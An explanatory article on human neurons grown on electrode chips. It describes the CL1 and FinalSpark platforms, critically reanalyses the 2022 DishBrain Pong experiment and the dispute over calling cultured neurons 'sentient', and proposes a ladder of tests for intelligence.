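# Whether small clusters of human neurons on chips could be sentient or intelligent, and how to test it

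## What are neuron-on-chip systems, and what do "sentient" and "intelligent" mean?

A neuron-on-chip system is a layer or small cluster of living neurons, usually human, growing on a chip with electrodes. Software sends electrical pulses to the cells, records how they fire, and turns the firing into an action, such as steering a robot or moving a paddle in a video game. *Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (Schottlender, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, dates the first prototype to 2000, when a research group connected neurons from a lamprey, an eel-like fish, to a mobile robot. Most of the cells used in the following years came from rodents. Human neurons became an option once stem-cell methods made them easy to grow. The field drew public attention in 2022, when a team led by the Australian company Cortical Labs reported, in a paper with "sentience" in its title, that neurons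 in a dish had learned to play Pong.

Two companies now sell or rent such systems to outside researchers. Engineers in the field often call the technology "synthetic biological intelligence". They do not agree on what the phrase covers, and the name is not evidence that the tissue is intelligent.

### From a skin cell to a neuron

These neurons are grown from an adult donor's ordinary skin or blood cells, not taken from a brain. Such cells still carry the genes for every other tissue, though most of those genes are switched off. About twenty years ago, the Japanese researcher Shinya Yamanaka found that switching a few embryonic genes back on returns a mature cell to an early state, from which it can become almost any type of cell. Biologists call the result an induced pluripotent stem cell. Undark's *As Brain Organoid Science Grows More Complex, So Do the Questions* recounts that before Yamanaka's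 discovery, human stem cells came from embryos, under tight regulation and amid much controversy.

Technicians turn the stem cells into neurons by feeding them particular molecules at particular times, imitating the signals an embryo would supply. *Embodied Neurocomputation* (Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Cortical Labs and the Honda Research Institute, describes a 90-day process in which stem cells become neural stem cells and then mature neurons. The researchers then stained the cells for characteristic proteins to check that they had grown neurons of the cortex (the brain's outer sheet) and the hippocampus (a region important for memory). "Mature" is a relative term, since Undark reports that lab-grown brain tissue starts to show some features of brain cells after birth only after more than nine months of growth.

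Neurons in a dish work much as they do in a brain. Each keeps a voltage across its membrane, and signals from other neurons push that voltage up or down. If the voltage passes a threshold, channels in the membrane open, producing a spike, a sharp rise and fall in voltage that lasts about a millisecond. The spike travels along the cell's output fibre to synapses, the junctions where one neuron releases chemicals that act on the next. Neurons in a dish grow fibres and synapses and start spiking on their own. Their synapses strengthen or weaken with use, which is the main way a culture could learn.

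A single neuron is more complex than a simple switch. *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (Patel, Tanveer and colleagues, 2025) cites work in which an artificial neural network needed five to eight hidden layers to imitate the input and output of one pyramidal cell, a common neuron in the cortex.

### Recording, stimulating and closing the loop

A multielectrode array detects neurons' electrical spikes from outside the cells. When a neuron fires close to an electrode on the chip, the voltage there changes briefly, and software logs the time and the electrode's number. The same electrode can pass a small current into the dish and make nearby cells fire.

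The electrodes give only a coarse view of the neurons' activity. In *Evaluating Encoding Strategies for Closed-Loop Classification in Biological Neural Networks*, Schottlender, Volkova and colleagues (2026) used a CL1, the machine that Cortical Labs sells, over the internet. They report that it has about 800,000 neurons on 64 electrodes, 60 of them usable. That is more than 13,000 neurons per usable electrode, and an electrode detects only the cells near it. Denser chips exist. *The Physical Basis of Prediction* (2025), a proposal for training brain tissue in virtual worlds, recommends arrays with thousands of electrodes for its more ambitious experiments.

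Stimulation and recording form a closed loop when the tissue's activity changes the stimulation it receives next. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, for example, software moves a marker around a six-by-six grid in search of "food". At each step, the software computes a number that depends on whether the smell of the food is strongest to the left, straight ahead, or to the right or behind. An encoder converts this number into the rate at which the chip delivers pulses. A decoder then counts spikes in three regions of the chip and corrects each count for that region's resting activity. The busiest region determines whether the marker goes forward, turns left or turns right. If the move earns a reward, the cells receive five short, regular bursts of pulses. Otherwise, they receive pulses at random times on randomly chosen electrodes.

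The cells have no access to the grid or the food. They get pulses at some rate, and programmers attached the label "turn left" to one patch of electrodes. This affects what one can conclude from a good score, but it doesn't make the experiment a trick, since a brain inside a skull also gets only spikes.

It also matters whether the learning happens in the cells or in the decoder. Zhou and colleagues kept the encoder, the decoder and the feedback rule fixed during each trial, so that a lasting improvement would have to come from the cells. In other systems, the decoder does some of the learning. Schottlender and colleagues used a single culture to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They shrank each image to sixteen pixels and delivered it as bursts of pulses on sixteen electrodes. They first trained a decoder on the responses without giving the cells feedback, then closed the loop by adding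 it. In the best configuration, accuracy was 91.9% before the feedback and 95.6% with it.

So most of that performance was in place before the culture received any feedback. Different images had produced different responses, and the software had learned to identify the images from those responses. The further gain might be learning by the cells, but it comes from the best of 55 sessions with that method, and every other method the team compared did worse with feedback than without. When neurons in a dish are said to "recognise digits", the software may be doing some of the recognising.

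### Flat cultures, organoids and assembloids

Both those experiments used dissociated cultures, in which technicians spread separate cells over a chip and the cells form connections with each other. Schottlender and colleagues' survey describes flat cultures of this kind as the most widely used. Cortical Labs claims that its machine keeps them alive for up to six months.

A brain organoid starts from stem cells too, but the cells form a small ball and arrange themselves into something like a piece of a developing brain. Newspapers often call organoids "mini-brains", which irritates many of the people who grow them. Hank Greely, a Stanford law professor who works with organoid researchers, told Undark that organoids are too small to be brains and, more importantly, have the wrong architecture. They also lack a blood supply, which starves the tissue of oxygen, limits how far it matures and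 eventually kills it, according to *Brain Organoid Computing* (Talavera and Ulmann, 2025).

Researchers fuse organoids of different types into an assembloid to study how brain regions communicate. In a paper published in July 2025, Annie Kathuria's laboratory at Johns Hopkins University described one that joined a brainstem organoid to other kinds of organoid. Kathuria considers it a rudimentary model of a fetal brain.

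| | Flat culture | Organoid | Assembloid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | A thin layer on a chip; about 800,000 neurons on a CL1, according to Schottlender and colleagues | About a millimetre wide at one month; Talavera and Ulmann give up to about 100,000 cells, Undark speaks of millions | Kathuria's was the size of a small blueberry |
| Cell types | Whatever the laboratory puts in: cortical neurons, sometimes hippocampal ones, with or without supporting cells | Several types, which develop together from the stem cells | The types found in each of its parts |
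| Anatomy | Nothing brain-like | Resembles part of one developing region | Several regions with connections between them |
| Lifespan | Up to six months on a CL1 (company claim) | From about 100 days to 15 months or more | Depends on its component organoids |
| Inputs | Pulses from the electrodes underneath | Pulses from electrodes at the surface, sometimes chemicals | The same, plus signals from one part to another |

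None of the three has eyes, skin or a body. The differences between them still matter, because most philosophical writing about whether neurons in a dish can feel is about organoids, while the best-known game-playing experiments used flat cultures. An argument based on an organoid's resemblance to a fetal brain does not apply to a layer of cells with little or no anatomical structure.

### The systems on the market in 2026

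Cortical Labs advertises the CL1 as the first "code deployable biological computer". It is a box that holds the chip, the cells' life support and a computer that simulates a world for them. HotHardware's *Cortical Labs Ships $35K Bio-Computer With Human Brain Cells For AI Research* reports that one unit costs $35,000, or $20,000 each if the customer buys a rack of thirty. Customers can also rent one remotely, and TechRadar's *What a deal! You can now rent human brain cells* gives the price as $300 a week. Renters write a program, send it to a machine in Melbourne and get the cells' electrical spikes back.

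Sources disagree on how many neurons a CL1 contains. IO+'s *World's first data center rack with living neurons unveiled* (2026), on a cluster of twenty CL1s in Singapore, gives 800,000 per unit, the same as Schottlender and colleagues. Tom's Hardware's *Human brain cells set to power two new data centers* gives 200,000. The Dresden group's earlier survey gives eight million, probably a typo that added a zero. RTVI's Russian-language report *«Подлинный сдвиг»* quotes The Straits Times as saying *at least* 200,000, which is compatible with 800,000. The 800,000 figure has better support, but it is a round number, and the count in living cultures surely varies from dish to dish.

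Cortical Labs makes stronger claims than these details support. Its home page offers "Artificial Actual Intelligence" and says its neurons "taught themselves" Pong, which leaves out the people who designed the feedback. Its partners can also be imprecise. NUS Medicine (2026), the medical school that hosts the Singapore cluster, wrote of "brain-like organoids" when it announced the project, although the published CL1 experiments described above used dissociated cultures.

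FinalSpark, a Swiss company, does use organoids. Its Neuroplatform holds small balls of human forebrain tissue, each in contact with eight electrodes. FinalSpark's *Instant Access to Human Neurons* advertises round-the-clock remote access through the programming language Python, with four shared or four dedicated organoids per subscription. The page lists no price, but Tom's Hardware's *Human brain organoid bioprocessors now available to rent for $500 per month* reported that academic customers paid $500 per user a month for the shared plan when paid access began. Schottlender and colleagues' survey estimates that each organoid has 10,000 to a million neurons and a working life of two to twelve weeks. Users can also stimulate the tissue chemically. National Geographic's *Scientists want to build 'living' computers* describes researchers exposing it to dopamine and serotonin, two of the brain's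 signalling chemicals, to train it. In a brain, these chemicals play a part in pleasure and mood, but that doesn't mean a cluster of cells enjoys them.

### Four properties, often confused

People who call a dish of neurons "sentient" or "intelligent" may have any of four properties in mind. *Responsiveness*, the weakest, means that a system changes its internal state in reaction to input. *Intelligence* is the capacity to adjust behaviour to reach goals as conditions change. *Phenomenal consciousness* is having subjective experience of any kind. *Sentience* is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure or pain. Philosophers call this goodness or badness *valence*.

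A thermostat is responsive, and it even appears to pursue a goal, since it holds a room at 20 degrees whatever the weather. But it has one fixed response, so if the boiler breaks, it will keep signalling for heat. It is minimally intelligent at most.

A chess program has much more intelligence, though only at chess. It can win from positions that no one has played before, it changes its plan when the opponent does something unexpected, and it beats every human. But hardly anyone thinks it feels bad when it loses.

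A newborn baby is nearly the opposite case. It can't feed itself or plan, and it would do worse than the chess program on almost any test of problem-solving, yet hardly anyone doubts that it can feel pain. So nearly everyone already judges that intelligence and sentience can each exist without much of the other.

Phenomenal consciousness and sentience are the hardest pair to separate, and none of these examples separates them. A creature that saw a patch of grey and didn't care about it at all would be phenomenally conscious but not sentient. Kataoka, Lee and Sawai (2024), in *Human Brain Organoid Research and Applications*, take this possibility seriously. They distinguish "non-valenced" experience from sentience, and both from more developed cognitive capacities, and they expect that organoids, if they ever become conscious, will have non-valenced experience first. The distinction matters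 in practice because animal-welfare law gives a model for protecting things that can suffer, but no one has worked out what, if anything, is owed to a thing that only sees grey.

This confusion is also common in the technical literature. Talavera and Ulmann write that experiments have characterised neural tissue as having a basic form of sentience, but add that this does not amount to consciousness. Sentience without consciousness is impossible under the definitions above, because pain has to be experienced to be pain. Their claim makes sense only if "sentience" means something closer to responsiveness, in which case they are claiming little more than that neurons react to electricity.

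Any live neuron is responsive, so a neuron-on-chip system is too. The remaining questions are whether it is intelligent and whether it feels anything.

Closed-loop experiments test for intelligence by measuring spikes, hits and errors. If a culture steers towards the food more often late in a session than early on, and controls rule out noise and clever software as the cause, that is evidence of learning and so some evidence of intelligence. Concluding that the culture also feels requires a further premise, that whatever learns in this way feels. Chess programs that improve through practice are a counterexample if, as is usually thought, they don't feel anything. Talavera and Ulmann also report that some researchers argue the ability to learn is not by itself a sign of consciousness.

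Someone who suspects that a culture does feel can fall back on the narrower premise that living neurons which learn also feel. This has some plausibility because a culture, unlike the chess program, is made of the same sort of cells as the newborn's brain. But the argument then depends mostly on the neurons and very little on the score. If the material is what counts, a culture that sits idle on its chip has nearly as good a claim to feeling as one that plays well, and a culture that fails every task might still be able to feel pain, like the newborn.

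## What did the Pong experiment show, and was "sentience" the right word for it?

The idea that a dish of neurons might be both intelligent and sentient is known mostly because of one experiment. In *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*, Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022) described DishBrain, a system in which flat cultures of mouse or human neurons moved the paddle in a simple version of Pong. Brett Kagan is chief scientific officer of Cortical Labs. The training method and the unusual sense of "sentience" both came from a theory of the brain by his co-author Karl Friston, a theoretical neuroscientist at University College London. The team claimed that the cultures learned, and that their behaviour was "intelligent and sentient". The game scores can be used to test the claim about learning, but the claim about sentience depends almost entirely on how the word is defined.

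### How the neurons played

The mouse neurons came from the cortex of embryos, with about 800,000 cells on each chip. The team grew all the human neurons from stem cells and used about a million cells per chip in the main experiment. The mouse cultures were ready to play after about ten days, once they were firing in synchrony, but the human cultures in the main experiment needed about eighty. Each chip had about 26,000 electrodes. The software could read 1,024 of them at a time but could send separately controlled pulses through only eight.

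The culture received all its information about the game through those eight electrodes. The game has one player, a bouncing ball and a paddle guarding one wall. The ball's position relative to the paddle determined which electrode delivered pulses, and the pulse rate rose from 4 per second when the ball was at the far wall to 40 per second when it reached the paddle's wall. Every ten milliseconds, the software counted spikes in other patches of the chip, which the team had labelled "up" or "down", and moved the paddle in the direction with more spikes. A correction factor evened out the patches' activity, because otherwise a culture with one naturally busier side would have driven the paddle into a corner.

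When the paddle met the ball, all eight electrodes pulsed together at 100 Hz (100 pulses per second) for 100 milliseconds. After a miss, the culture got pulses at 5 Hz for four seconds, at random moments on randomly chosen electrodes and at twice the voltage. After a pause, the ball restarted in a random direction. The decoder did not learn during the main experiment, so it couldn't have produced an improvement by itself.

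The NESS (2022), a sceptics' blog, rightly called Pong "essentially just a metaphor" for the pulses and spikes, which programmers could have drawn as hundreds of other games. But this is a stronger objection to the videos than to the result. If cells change their firing so that a particular kind of stimulation follows less often, they have learned something, whatever game is on the screen.

### Why random pulses should teach anything

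Animal trainers use food as a reward, but nobody knows what would reward a culture of neurons. Friston's *free energy principle* suggests a substitute. On this theory, anything that keeps itself distinct from its surroundings, from a single cell to a brain, behaves as if it had a model of the world and worked to keep its sensory input close to what the model predicts. The mismatch is called *surprise* and is defined as the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigns to an input. An input with a probability of 1 in 2 has a surprise of 0.69, and one with a probability of 1 in 100 has a surprise of 4.6.

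Computing surprise exactly would mean adding up every possible cause of an input, which is usually impossible. Friston works instead with *variational free energy*, a quantity that is easier to compute and can never be smaller than surprise:

F = −ln p(o) + D[q(s) ‖ p(s | o)]

Here o is the input, s is the hidden state of the world that caused it, and q(s) is the system's current estimate of that state. The first term is the surprise. The second measures how far the estimate is from the best one given the input, and is zero when they match.

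So a system can reduce F by improving its estimate, which shrinks the second term and corresponds to perception. It can also shrink the first term by acting on the world so that its input is less surprising. *Active inference* is the theory that perception and action both serve to reduce F. Writers in the field say that such a system has "beliefs", by which they mean probability distributions encoded in its physical state. A culture could have beliefs in this sense without thinking anything.

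DishBrain's feedback uses this idea. No model can predict random pulses, so a culture can reduce its surprise only by missing less often. If the theory holds for a layer of cells, the cultures should shift towards firing patterns that return the ball, without any reward in the usual sense. A culture that avoids random pulses may or may not dislike them, since the equation doesn't require it to.

### The scores

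Kagan and colleagues scored play by average rally length, the number of hits divided by the number of misses. A paddle that hits 50% of balls has an average rally length of 50/50 = 1.00, and one that hits 55% has an average of 55/45 = 1.22. Five extra hits per hundred balls therefore raise the score by 22%, so percentage gains in rally length make improvements in play sound larger than they are.

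The main analysis used 399 twenty-minute sessions. The team compared the first five minutes of play with the last fifteen in two groups of playing cultures and three kinds of control. One control was a chip with nutrient fluid and no cells. Another was resting cultures, whose firing moved the paddle although they received no pulses about the ball. The third was a simulation in which random noise moved the paddle. The rally lengths below are from Kagan and colleagues' supplementary tables. The hit rates come from reversing the formula, so they are approximate.

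| Group | Sessions | Independent units | Rally length, first 5 min | Rally length, last 15 min | Approximate hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human neurons | 138 | 11 cultures | 0.674 | 1.129 | 40% → 53% |
| Mouse neurons | 101 | 9 cultures | 0.780 | 1.020 | 44% → 50% |
| Fluid, no cells | 80 | 6 chips | 0.900 | 0.872 | 47% → 47% |
| Resting cultures | 42 | 20 cultures | 0.765 | 0.815 | 43% → 45% |
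| Simulated noise | 38 | 3 random seeds | 0.832 | 0.801 | 45% → 44% |

Only the two groups that played, the human and mouse cultures, improved significantly. A paddle moving at random hits about 45% of the balls. In the last fifteen minutes, the human cultures hit roughly six to nine more balls per hundred than the controls, and the mouse cultures hit four to six more. The difference is real, but even the best group played poorly, missing nearly half the balls.

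The standardised effect sizes look larger. Hedges' g is the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread within the groups, and 0.8 conventionally counts as large. In the last fifteen minutes, g for the human cultures was 0.83 against the cell-free chips, 1.14 against the resting cultures and 1.68 against simulated noise. For the mouse cultures, it was 0.55, 0.82 and 1.30. Group differences in how scores changed over time accounted for about 18% of the variation not explained by other factors in the analysis (a partial eta squared of 0.181). These figures are compatible with weak play because scores within each group varied little.

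Other measures gave mostly similar results. The human cultures missed the opening ball of a rally 54.5% of the time at first and 48.2% later, while the cell-free chips got slightly worse. The results for longer rallies are less clear. The share of rallies with more than three hits rose from 4.4% to 10.6% in the human cultures, but it reached 9.3% on the cell-free chips, and the difference was not statistically significant. The mouse cultures reached 12.2% and did beat the cell-free chips.

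### How much of the gain is a bad start?

The human cultures began below the controls, at 0.674 against 0.900 for the cell-free chips, so part of their improvement only brought them up to the level of those chips.

The human cultures started with a rally length of 0.674 and gained 0.455. About half of that gain, 0.226, only brought them up to 0.900, where the cell-free chips started. The share is about a third if the comparison is with simulated noise, and a fifth if it is with the resting cultures. Kagan and colleagues suggest that the cells may at first have controlled the paddle badly, or "explored". A more mundane possibility is that the first minutes of stimulation disrupt a culture's firing, and the disruption wears off.

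So the before-and-after comparison exaggerates the learning. But a bad start can't account for all of it, because the human cultures also finished above every control.

The number of independent observations is a more serious problem. The 138 human sessions came from 11 cultures, about a dozen sessions each, but the statistical tests counted every session as a separate observation. (The supplementary tables list 394 degrees of freedom, which is 399 sessions minus five groups.) Sessions from the same culture are unlikely to be independent, because a lopsided culture probably stays lopsided from one session to the next. Kagan and colleagues found that lopsided cultures played worse, and that beyond a certain degree of asymmetry they did no better than controls.

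The standard correction for such clusters is to divide the number of sessions by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of sessions per culture and ρ is the correlation between sessions from the same culture. The supplementary tables don't give ρ. If it were 0.2, the 138 human sessions would carry about as much information as 42 independent ones. The human cultures' lead over the empty chips would still be well supported, but the mouse cultures' lead would become doubtful. If ρ were 0.5, the human sessions would be equivalent to only about 20 independent ones, and even the human result would be doubtful. The team made its raw data public, so anyone can redo the analysis by culture.

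The comparison between species is the weakest of the headline results. Kagan and colleagues presented the human cultures' higher final score as preliminary evidence that human neurons process information better than rodent neurons. The difference was modest (g = 0.36, p = 0.046) and would not be significant after a mild correction for clustering. The human cultures were also older and had more cells, and the mouse cultures had slightly more long rallies. In the main text, the team describes the human cultures as significantly worse than the mouse cultures in the first five minutes, but the supplementary table lists p = 0.08 for that comparison, above the team's own threshold of 0.05.

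The team did not randomise the experiments, and the experimenters knew which condition they were running. They argued that this could not bias the results, and they hid the labels where possible before the final analysis. Because software scored the games, this is less worrying than in a trial where people judge the outcome. Stray electrical signals are a more likely source of error. The chip can record its own pulses as spikes, and in a pilot study the team found that the filter meant to prevent this was failing. They replaced it before the main experiment. If leftover artefacts had caused the improvement, the chips without cells would have improved too, and they did not.

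### Which part of the feedback mattered?

In a second experiment, with 486 sessions, the team changed what followed a hit or a miss. Some cultures got the usual feedback, a regular burst after a hit and random pulses after a miss. In a *silent* condition, stimulation stopped after a miss for as long as the random pulses would have lasted, and the ball then restarted in a random direction. In a *no-feedback* condition, the ball bounced off the wall behind the paddle and play continued, so the cultures still received the ball's position but no signal that they had missed.

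In the last fifteen minutes, rallies were longer than at rest by 43.4% in cultures with the usual feedback, 21.4% in the silent condition, and 8.2% without feedback. Only the cultures with the usual feedback improved over the session. Since all three groups received pulses about the ball, this is the best evidence in the paper that the consequences of a miss matter.

However, running the game lengthens rallies somewhat even without neurons, so those percentages shouldn't be compared with zero. In a related test, Kagan and colleagues put human kidney cells, which don't fire, on the same kind of chip. Rallies were 18.7% longer than at rest with kidney cells and 14.4% longer with no cells at all, perhaps because of residual noise from the electrodes. The two tests used different sets of sessions, so the comparison is rough, but the silent condition's 21.4% looks similar to the kidney cells'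 result, while the 43.4% is well above it.

This supports the free energy principle only weakly, because the feedback after a miss differs from the feedback after a hit in more than its predictability. It lasts forty times as long and uses twice the voltage, which the team thought might be enough to force cells to fire. Takuya Isomura, a neuroscientist at the RIKEN Center for Brain Science in Japan, made a similar point in Scientific American's *Neurons in a Dish Learn to Play Pong*, where he said it was unclear whether the neurons were acting to create a predictable environment or responding to some other aspect of the signals. He has published with Friston on free energy in cultured neurons, so he is not an opponent of the theory.

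Kagan and colleagues themselves suggest a more ordinary mechanism. Rapid, regular bursts are known to strengthen synapses, and random pulses may disrupt connections. If so, firing patterns that came just before a hit would tend to persist, and those that came just before a miss would tend to disappear. This kind of learning doesn't require a model of the world. The team sees it as one way cells might minimise free energy, but it would work just as well if the free-energy theory were false.

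The silent condition is also hard for the theory to explain. A stretch with no pulses seems about as predictable as input can be, so on a simple reading a culture might be expected to act to produce it. Kagan and colleagues reply that the silence ends with a ball flying off in a random direction, which makes it less predictable than successful play. They also measured the *entropy* of the cultures' own firing, which is how unpredictable it is, on average, whether an electrode records a spike in a given tenth of a second. Entropy rose after random pulses, as they had predicted. But when they adjusted it for the number of spikes, it was higher after silence than after random pulses, although the silent cultures learned less. The team concedes that the results are supportive but not conclusive, and that minimising surprise may be too simple an account.

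The experiment lacks an important control. A culture could receive the same mixture of regular bursts and random pulses, but on a schedule recorded from another culture's game, so that its own hits and misses didn't affect the stimulation. If it still improved, the cause would be the stimulation itself rather than feedback on its play. Kagan and colleagues list stimulation decoupled from the game among the experiments still to do.

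The cultures quickly lost whatever they learned. The team ran them three times a day for three days and found no dependable improvement from one day to the next. The cultures seemed to relearn the game in each session. Kagan and colleagues attribute this to using cortical cells, which they say are not specialised for long-term memory. They may be right, but learning that vanishes between sessions is harder to distinguish from a temporary adjustment to stimulation.

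### What other neuroscientists made of it

Independent neuroscientists mostly praised the experiment and were unsurprised by the finding. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study in which human and mouse neurons* (2022), Tara Spires-Jones of the University of Edinburgh called the work robust and "super cool". She was not surprised by the result because brain networks learn by changing their firing in response to input, and she described the neurons' behaviour as simple circuit responses.

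In 2008, fourteen years before the Pong study, Steve Potter's group at the Georgia Institute of Technology reported that cultured rat neurons could learn goal-directed behaviour, according to Scientific American. Potter praised the newer work for its better electrodes and analysis, and for using human cells as well as rodent ones. He also called the choice of Pong "a brilliant decision", because people interested in AI are keen on anything that can play it. He was presumably right, but this is praise for the presentation. Kagan and colleagues cite his group's papers but describe their own study as the first to establish adaptive, goal-directed behaviour in a dish. That claim is hard to reconcile with the 2008 result unless "first" is read narrowly.

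None of these three commentators endorsed the word "sentience" in the remarks that the two outlets published. Many of their colleagues attacked it.

### The quarrel over the word

*A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023) disputes the experiment's key claim, that a single layer of cortical neurons can display "intelligent and sentient behavior". Ilya Monosov and Emmanuel Procyk wrote it as a letter to *Neuron*, the journal that had published the experiment, and 28 other scientists commented on it and signed it. The signatories described a widespread negative reaction among scientists, alongside the enthusiastic press coverage, and argued that this reaction was legitimate.

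According to The Ethics Blog, from Uppsala University's Centre for Research Ethics & Bioethics, the critics accused Kagan's team of misrepresenting the findings through its choice of terms and overselling their importance for medicine and society. Reporters tend to repeat claims from abstracts and press statements, and scientists then amplify them in interviews. The coverage partly bears this out. An AFP report on Medical Xpress (2022) repeated the phrase "intelligent and sentient behavior" in its opening sentence. Cosmos, an Australian science magazine, summed up the achievement as "create sentience", though it added that such a big claim would need strong evidence.

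Kagan, Razi and colleagues replied in the same issue with *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience* (2023). They denied wanting a media buzz and said they had meant "sentience" to be "deflationary". They explained that it was one of many familiar words with exact technical meanings in the literature on the free energy principle, such as "surprise", which is a negative log probability, and "belief", which is a probability distribution. They had added a definition of "sentience" during peer review. They also pointed out that researchers have counted at least 71 definitions of "intelligence", many of which fit their use of that word.

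They conceded that they had left out earlier work their critics identified, which they attributed to lack of space. They also agreed that definitions matter, and proposed that papers in the field include glossaries and that researchers from different disciplines work out a common set of terms. They invited collaborators to join that effort.

Kagan and colleagues added a definition under which a system is sentient if it is "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. The quoted words come from an earlier paper by Friston and two co-authors. Elsewhere in the article, Kagan and colleagues write that sentient behaviour requires a system to learn how the world affects its internal states and how those states affect the world. The system also has to infer from its input when to act in a particular way and what the action will do.

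The word "feel" doesn't appear in any of this. Kagan told Scientific American that the neurons showed no signs of consciousness. *Playing Brains* (Milford, Shaw and Starke, 2023) reports that his team had already distinguished sentience from consciousness in a commentary on brain organoids. The commentary cited blindsight in support, a condition in which people with damage to the visual cortex respond to things they say they can't see. Blindsight does suggest that a nervous system can respond to its senses without conscious experience. But that makes it an odd reason to call the response sentient, since these patients are usually described as responding to an object *without* consciously seeing it.

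### What else would count as sentient?

Without the qualification about adaptive internal processes, "responsive to sensory impressions" covers an ordinary thermostat, provided that a temperature reading counts as a sensory impression. Nothing in the definition explains why a temperature reading shouldn't count when eight trains of electrical pulses do.

The qualification is meant to exclude such things, and it does exclude an ordinary thermostat, which has one fixed response, but not a thermostat that learns. Some models learn how quickly a particular house warms up and start the boiler early enough to reach 20 degrees by seven in the morning. Such a thermostat learns how its own actions change the temperature, uses its readings to time those actions, and predicts the result. It meets the conditions for sentient behaviour at least as clearly as the cultures do, and it retains what it has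 learned from one day to the next. Adaptive noise-cancelling headphones also qualify. A microphone inside the earpiece picks up the remaining noise, and the circuit keeps adjusting the sound it plays to minimise that noise.

Software that learns to play Pong also qualifies. It takes in information about the ball, changes itself in response to its results, and plays far better than any culture. DeepMind's programs mastered the game years before DishBrain. Even DishBrain's own equipment came close to qualifying. In one pilot study, an algorithm selected which electrodes controlled the paddle, measured how many balls were returned, and shifted its selections towards the layouts that worked.

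A defender could restrict the definition to living things, and Kagan and colleagues describe the free energy principle as an account of *biotic* self-organisation. That would exclude the headphones but still include a great many organisms. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Brain Cells, Slime Mould, and Sentience Semantics* gives the example of slime mould, a single-celled organism. When researchers laid out food in a miniature copy of a large urban area, the mould grew a network much like the real transport links. It responds to its surroundings and adapts, as the definition requires, but few people would worry about hurting it by digging it up.

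The qualification answers the criticism that the word had no defined meaning. A reader who reaches the introduction can find out what the team meant by "sentient", and the cultures probably were sentient in that sense, if they learned at all. But that sense is a form of adaptive responsiveness, somewhere between responsiveness and intelligence as the previous section defined them, and it has no necessary connection with pain or pleasure. The paper's title also uses the word "sentience", but neither the title nor the abstract defines it, and many readers get no further.

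Kagan and colleagues are right that scientists may give ordinary words technical meanings, but "sentience" can mislead readers here. When physicists speak of the "flavour" of a quark, nobody thinks they mean taste. But people do wonder whether human neurons in a dish can suffer, and a paper with "exhibit sentience" in its title appears to tell them that the neurons can.

Pär Segerdahl, the editor of The Ethics Blog, similarly argues that a technical concept counts as a concept of sentience only if it takes account of how people ordinarily use the word. If it doesn't, the study may be good science about something else. The ordinary use also carries legal weight. The Oxford Uehiro Centre notes that Britain passed an Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act in the same year as the Pong paper. The Act covers vertebrates, octopuses and their relatives, and crabs and lobsters, and its purpose is to prevent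 suffering.

The word's ties to consciousness research also weaken the claim that it was deflationary. The team took its definition from a paper titled *Sentience and the Origins of Consciousness*. In their reply, Kagan and colleagues also defend their terminology on the ground that it supports current collaborations to test theories of consciousness. It is understandable, then, that outsiders take the word to imply consciousness. Milford and colleagues suggest that DishBrain itself may not be conscious, but argue that anyone who accepts the free energy principle as a guide to consciousness should worry about more advanced versions.

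The word "adaptive" would have been enough. The title "In vitro neurons adapt their activity when embodied in a simulated game-world" would have described everything the team measured, and it would probably have prevented the critical letter that thirty people signed.

### Learning, intelligence and feeling

The case for *learning* is fairly good. Cultures of both species improved within a session, and the controls did not. The improvement also depended on what followed a miss, which is hard to explain by stray electricity or constant paddle movement. But the improvement was small and didn't last until the next day, and the main experiment used only twenty cultures. Reanalyzing the data by culture could strengthen or overturn the case, as could a test with a feedback schedule taken from another culture, which the experiment lacked. On present evidence, short-lived learning is more likely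 than not.

The case for *intelligence* is weaker. Kagan defines intelligence as the ability to collate information and apply it adaptively in a given environment, and by that standard a culture that learns Pong has a little. If intelligence means reaching goals as conditions change, the experiment hardly tested it. The wiring, the rules and the meaning of each electrode stayed the same throughout, and nobody checked whether a culture could adapt if "up" and "down" were swapped. The programmers also chose the goal. A better score at Pong doesn't by itself show intelligence, because researchers have since reported that a slab of gel improved at the game too.

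The experiment provides almost no evidence either way about *felt experience*. The team measured hits, misses and spikes, none of which would have come out differently if the cultures had felt something. Kagan's remark that they showed no signs of consciousness is fair, but it is weak reassurance because nobody had a way to look for them. People who thought before October 2022 that a flat layer of cortical neurons was very unlikely to feel anything have no reason to change their minds because it returned a few more balls, and neither do people who were already worried that it might.

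## How could one test whether cultured neurons are intelligent?

A culture that hits a few more balls after five minutes of Pong has changed in some way, but the claims that it adapted, that it learned and that it is intelligent each need separate evidence. Many disputes about neurons on chips begin when someone presents evidence for one of these claims as evidence for another.

### A ladder of claims

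The claims form a rough ladder, from one that any healthy culture satisfies to one that would impress almost anybody.

| Claim | Observation it needs |
|---|---|
| Response | Different inputs reliably produce different activity |
| Lasting change | After a period of stimulation, the same input produces different activity, and the difference outlasts the stimulation |
| Feedback-dependent improvement | The score rises when the tissue receives the consequences of its own actions, and rises less when it receives the same pulses on a schedule unrelated to them |
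| Retention | After a rest without training, the tissue starts above its original level, and above untrained tissue of the same age |
| Transfer | Practice at one task gives the tissue a head start on a different one |
| Flexible pursuit of a goal | When conditions change so that the old behaviour fails, the tissue finds another way to the same result |

Suppose a culture is balancing a pole on a simulated cart. It responds if it fires differently when the pole leans left than when it leans right. It pursues a goal flexibly if it can balance the pole again after someone swaps the "push left" and "push right" electrodes.

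A lasting change in a culture's responses isn't necessarily an improvement, since a culture that the electrodes have partly killed also responds differently afterwards. Tests of retention need a comparison with untrained cultures, because young cultures keep growing new connections and might play better a week later without any practice. The claims also needn't be met in order, since a person with severe amnesia may remember nothing of yesterday's training and still solve a new problem today.

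Researchers have been working on the middle of this ladder for about 25 years. In their survey, Schottlender and colleagues credit Shahaf and Marom with first demonstrating feedback-driven learning in cultured cortical networks, in the early 2000s. Experimenters in that period stimulated the culture slowly and stopped as soon as it gave the desired response. *Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction*, a 2025 review, describes a later experiment in which cultures controlled the pitch and roll of a simulated aircraft and got better at keeping it stable.

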